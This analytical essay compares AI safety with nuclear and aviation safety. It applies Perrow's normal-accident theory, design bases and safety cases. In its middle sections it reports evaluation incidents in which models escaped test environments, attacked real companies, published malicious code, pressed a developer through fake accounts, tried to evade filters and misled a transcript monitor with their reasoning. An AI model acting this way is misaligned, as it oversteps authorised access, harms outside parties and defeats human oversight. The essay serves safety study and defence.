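A planted error that spreads down a chain of agents is evidence of tight coupling, but weaker evidence of interactive complexity, because the spread of a single error may be predictable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without planted errors and measured how much each agent's output changed. They then combined these measurements to predict how strongly whole systems would react, across six ways of arranging the agents. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Engineers can use such predictions to decide where to put checks. However, the method covers only the kinds of error the researchers thought to plant, and Perrow worried about the kinds that people don't anticipate.

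Reid and colleagues recount an episode closer to what Perrow meant. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, four agents were organising an event in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Every agent that found the file then treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. Neither the invented list nor the empty file would have mattered much alone, and few designers would have predicted their combined effect. The episode was as complex as a normal accident, but the harm was trivial, and the system was slow and loosely coupled enough for people to notice the mistake and eventually stop the search.

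### Do different models fail together?

Heavy reliance on a few models is the nearest equivalent in AI to the concentrations Perrow warned about. If thousands of organisations use the same model, a single flaw can affect them all, which would be a common-mode failure. Maas recommended a variety of designs for this reason, but using models from different companies works only if the models make different mistakes.

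In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
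| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models, but the chance figures are based on every wrong answer being equally likely to be chosen.

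*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters with independent errors cuts the variance of the error by 67 per cent. At a correlation of 0.77, it falls by only 15 per cent (1 − (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3), so the second and third models add little.

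Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left about 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) without one. Good recruiters would also agree to some extent, so not all of the difference is error, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has fewer second chances than if the firms judged independently.

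These results support Perrow's point about concentration more firmly than any evidence so far supports the claim that AI is prone to normal accidents. Buying from several suppliers gives some protection, but less than the number of suppliers suggests. The false list spread in the AI Village even though it had a mixture of models.

### Reliable organisations, or drifting ones?

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on research into high-reliability organisations to argue that catastrophic AI errors are avoidable. He wrote that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organisation. They should look for anomalies and near misses, practise handling surprises, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

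Dietterich would not deploy the system if the people cannot meet that standard. His example was the South Wales police's use of face recognition. Across 15 deployments, the system found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Officers at a public event could check each alarm carefully, but an officer with a body camera facing a possibly armed suspect could not. As in Maas's exceptions, the deciding factor is how much time people have to catch an error.

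Two of his technical proposals look weaker now. He wanted AI systems built from varied models, but the errors of different models turn out to overlap. He also wanted AI to watch the human team for overconfidence and inattention and to be able to halt operations, but Maas warned that this kind of safeguard could fail in new ways.

A bigger difficulty is that AI developers may not behave like high-reliability organisations. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that they are becoming less like them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster. Engineers kept finding erosion in the booster seals, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous.

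Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. Because companies and countries are competing, anyone who asks for a delay has to justify it, and each uneventful release makes the next look safer. Safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide. The companies also largely write, test and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the official certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Outsiders have difficulty checking the companies because expertise is concentrated inside them.

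Their evidence is suggestive at best, and they admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have revised their safety policies, but organisations learning under difficult conditions might have a similar record. To distinguish drift from learning, they propose checking whether companies change their policies in response to new safety findings or to moves by competitors. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends that way.

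If they are right, the danger is mostly ordinary failure, as it was at Fukushima. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws the same lesson from Japan, where nuclear governance before 2011 encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. TEPCO ignored good practice that already existed in other countries. AI developers, by contrast, have few settled standards, and Barkett and colleagues fear that whatever the industry does will become the standard.

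### Would Perrow have abandoned AI?

Bianchi and colleagues follow Perrow closely, except in his willingness to give up a technology. They write that "abandoning AI is not an option" because the economy's future depends on it too heavily. The American regulator who declined to ban General Electric's reactor containment in the 1970s reasoned in much the same way, and Perrow considered such dependence part of the danger.

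The two positions are closer than they sound. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues thought AI unlikely to cause severe destruction or death, and Perrow argued for abolishing only potentially catastrophic systems that nobody could break into modules. "AI" is far too broad a category for Perrow's test, which has to be applied to each use separately. The accounting agents pass easily, since a simple check loosens their coupling. A weapon valued for reacting faster than any person might well fail, because adding time for a check would defeat its purpose. Dietterich's refusal to put face recognition on body cameras rejects one use of AI, and people can accept it without giving up AI altogether.

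## What would a design basis be for an AI system, and what happens outside it?

If people have to judge each use of AI separately, they need to know which conditions each judgment covers. Nuclear engineers state such conditions in a design basis. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical systems such as flight controls, want AI developers to consider doing the same (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2025).

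To argue that a system is safe, engineers first describe its surroundings and what it has to do there. They then look for whatever could cause harm and choose the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, as the design basis. They write safety requirements to cover these events, check that the finished system meets those requirements, and present the whole argument to whoever decides whether the system may operate.

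The design basis is therefore a premise, and if it leaves out the event that happens, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step is sound. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, when the systems of modern aircraft have caused accidents, the fault has always been in the safety requirements rather than in a failure to meet them. On the 737 MAX, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

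Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "design basis events" for AI, but they don't give an AI counterpart for each part of a design basis. The comparison below goes further than theirs.

| Part of a design basis | At a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hazards | Earthquakes and tsunamis up to a given size | Misuse, wrong answers, harmful actions by the model |
| Assumed surroundings | Ground level, power from the grid | Users, tools, permissions, internet access |
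| Safety margin | Strength beyond the expected shaking | Allowance for a model that is more capable than its tests showed |
| What should still work when an assumption fails | Emergency power and cooling | A monitor that can stop the system, and a model that stops by itself |

The closest thing most AI systems have to a design basis is their tested conditions, meaning the inputs, tools, permissions and surroundings under which someone has checked their behaviour. These conditions offer much less assurance than a design basis does. Engineers can calculate that a wall built for a ten-metre wave will also stop a five-metre one, but nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave in conditions that haven't been tested.

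*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety margin, in which the developer assumes that a released model will become more capable through a year of better prompts and supporting software, and through further training. Once the model has improved that much, the developer has to make a new safety argument. But some assumptions have no margin. A test computer is no longer isolated once it has any connection to the internet, so isolation has a cliff edge, as flood protection did at Fukushima.

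### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went outside the design basis in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth on 9 September.

The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and its client had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

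- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to complete its task and attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded and altered user records.
- **An internal research model** broke into an outside system, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.
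- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the test did not work, and the model went on to enter an outside system.

Anthropic had begun looking for such cases because OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and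 the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### How Anthropic judged its models

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had written that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet, and for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. It found no sign that they had coordinated, hidden anything or pursued goals beyond the task.

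The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the computer output from the model's run, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, and they judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was settling on its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent. It still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

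Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays it acted against the company 69 per cent of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A safeguard that corrects one model's mistake may therefore do little to correct another's.

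### Normal accidents, ordinary failures or both?

Most of what went wrong was ordinary failure. Neither company had made sure that the environments were sealed, and no live monitor stopped the runs. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Outside security experts also saw a need for stronger operational controls (Simmons, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, 2026). Bloomfield and Rushby divide threats beyond the design basis into true unknowns and known threats that people dismissed or ignored. An open connection belongs with the known threats, as the Fukushima tsunami did.

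The incidents also had some of the interactive complexity that Perrow described. The statement that there was no internet access would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but with the connection open, it gave the models a reason to dismiss the evidence they saw. The Opus 4.6 case comes closest to a normal accident, because the harm required the combination of an unreachable target, a broken command and an open connection.

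But tight coupling was missing, because the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to step in. The two companies also had not tried as hard to be safe as Perrow's definition requires. These were ordinary failures that complexity made worse, which is close to what he eventually said about Fukushima. OpenAI's case is harder to classify, since a routine check of the settings would not have revealed a flaw nobody knew about.

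Sealing the environments would have prevented the harm in Anthropic's four cases but would not have corrected the models. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

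### Why the limits are harder to draw

A routine check could have found the open connection. Predicting what the models would do with it was harder, partly because their surroundings can't be ranked on a single scale. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height, so protection against a high one covers the lower ones. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that events can vary along many dimensions, and that for AI it may be difficult to list a set of events that adequately covers the possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the model has internet access, give more than a million combinations (2^20).

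Passing one hard test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next. When Anthropic placed a newer model, Claude Opus 5, at the decision points from the incidents, it declined to take the next step every time in Mythos 5's run but almost never in the research model's run. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds.

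Models also change much faster than reactors. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use. Small training choices can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some exercises in respecting boundaries. Staff found that version more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on safety, but Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Uses change as well, and the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know the conditions in which customers will use it.

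A model may also detect that it is being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness. People usually worry that models will behave well only while they think they are being tested. Mythos 5 showed a different danger when it did actual harm while writing that its surroundings were not real.

This is hard to measure with simulated tests. In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was at least partly fake, so the results can't show what the newer models would do in a real system. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether those models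 behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested.

### Defence in depth

If nobody can foresee every condition, other safeguards have to work when an assumption fails. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends defence in depth for advanced AI. It gives the example of an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. One of that bomb's four safety mechanisms held and prevented a disaster, but the same accident had defeated the other three.

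Anthropic later checked which of its other safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. The two filters in the table had not been running because they would have blocked the hacking the exercises were meant to measure.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking in released models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
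| Filter against dangerous actions by coding agents | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The monitor missed Mythos 5's run because it read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. This was a common-mode failure because the same false belief undermined both the model's caution and the monitor meant to catch the model.

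Anthropic has since added live monitoring and now asks its partners to verify isolation before every test. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, which would make the second statement false. But instructions can become less effective within a few steps. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of its limits came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

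Maas's objection that safeguards add complexity applies here too. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing Perrow's 1984 book, agree that protective measures must reduce coupling and complexity. They favour simple guards outside the AI, modelled on reactor protection systems, which check a few measurements such as pressure and temperature without tracking every detail of the core. A program that blocks all outgoing traffic from a test computer would be such a guard. They are scornful of developers who rely on adjusting the model itself, and compare this to having a fox guard a henhouse.

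The nuclear comparison has limits. Ee and colleagues point out that engineers can estimate how often a piece of hardware fails, but software failures come from the system as a whole and are harder to predict. A second copy of a program will usually contain the same flaw. AI systems can also fail in many more ways than reactors, whose accidents follow a few known paths. When the filter blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the filter, whereas a tsunami does not adapt to a seawall.

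AI has one advantage over a nuclear plant in that stopping a test run ends the model's activity at once, whereas Fukushima's fuel kept producing heat after shutdown. But stopping the run does not recover data the model has already sent elsewhere.

### Safety cases

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. When an assumption might fail, the method helps mainly by putting it in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to record specific doubts, called defeaters, and either refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. A safety case for Anthropic's hacking exercises would have needed evidence that the environment was sealed, and a reviewer could have asked what the model would do if it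 wasn't.

If an assumption fails during operation, the safety case no longer holds, but someone still has to notice the failure and have the power to stop the run.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar argument from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the same model had entered an outside system in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. That happened in a test, so it does not refute METR's conclusion. But the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety if a serious one can go unnoticed for seven months.

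*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release. It argues that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. A safety case that only collects favourable results at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the developer already wanted to do. Under the paper's approach, the safety case for Mythos 5 would have had to justify leaving out the boundary exercises.

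They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that critics in other industries say it gives false assurance. They add that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

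The nuclear comparison is weakest on the kind of evidence available. A nuclear engineer can argue that a civil power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much stronger than an argument from probabilities. AI developers cannot yet argue this way, because nobody understands in enough detail how a trained model works. They have to rely on testing the model from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence.

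Testing also cannot show that a risk is as low as a safety case might have to claim. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit, a developer relying on the operating record alone would need about 30 million years without such an event (3 ÷ 10^−7), under conditions that matched future use.
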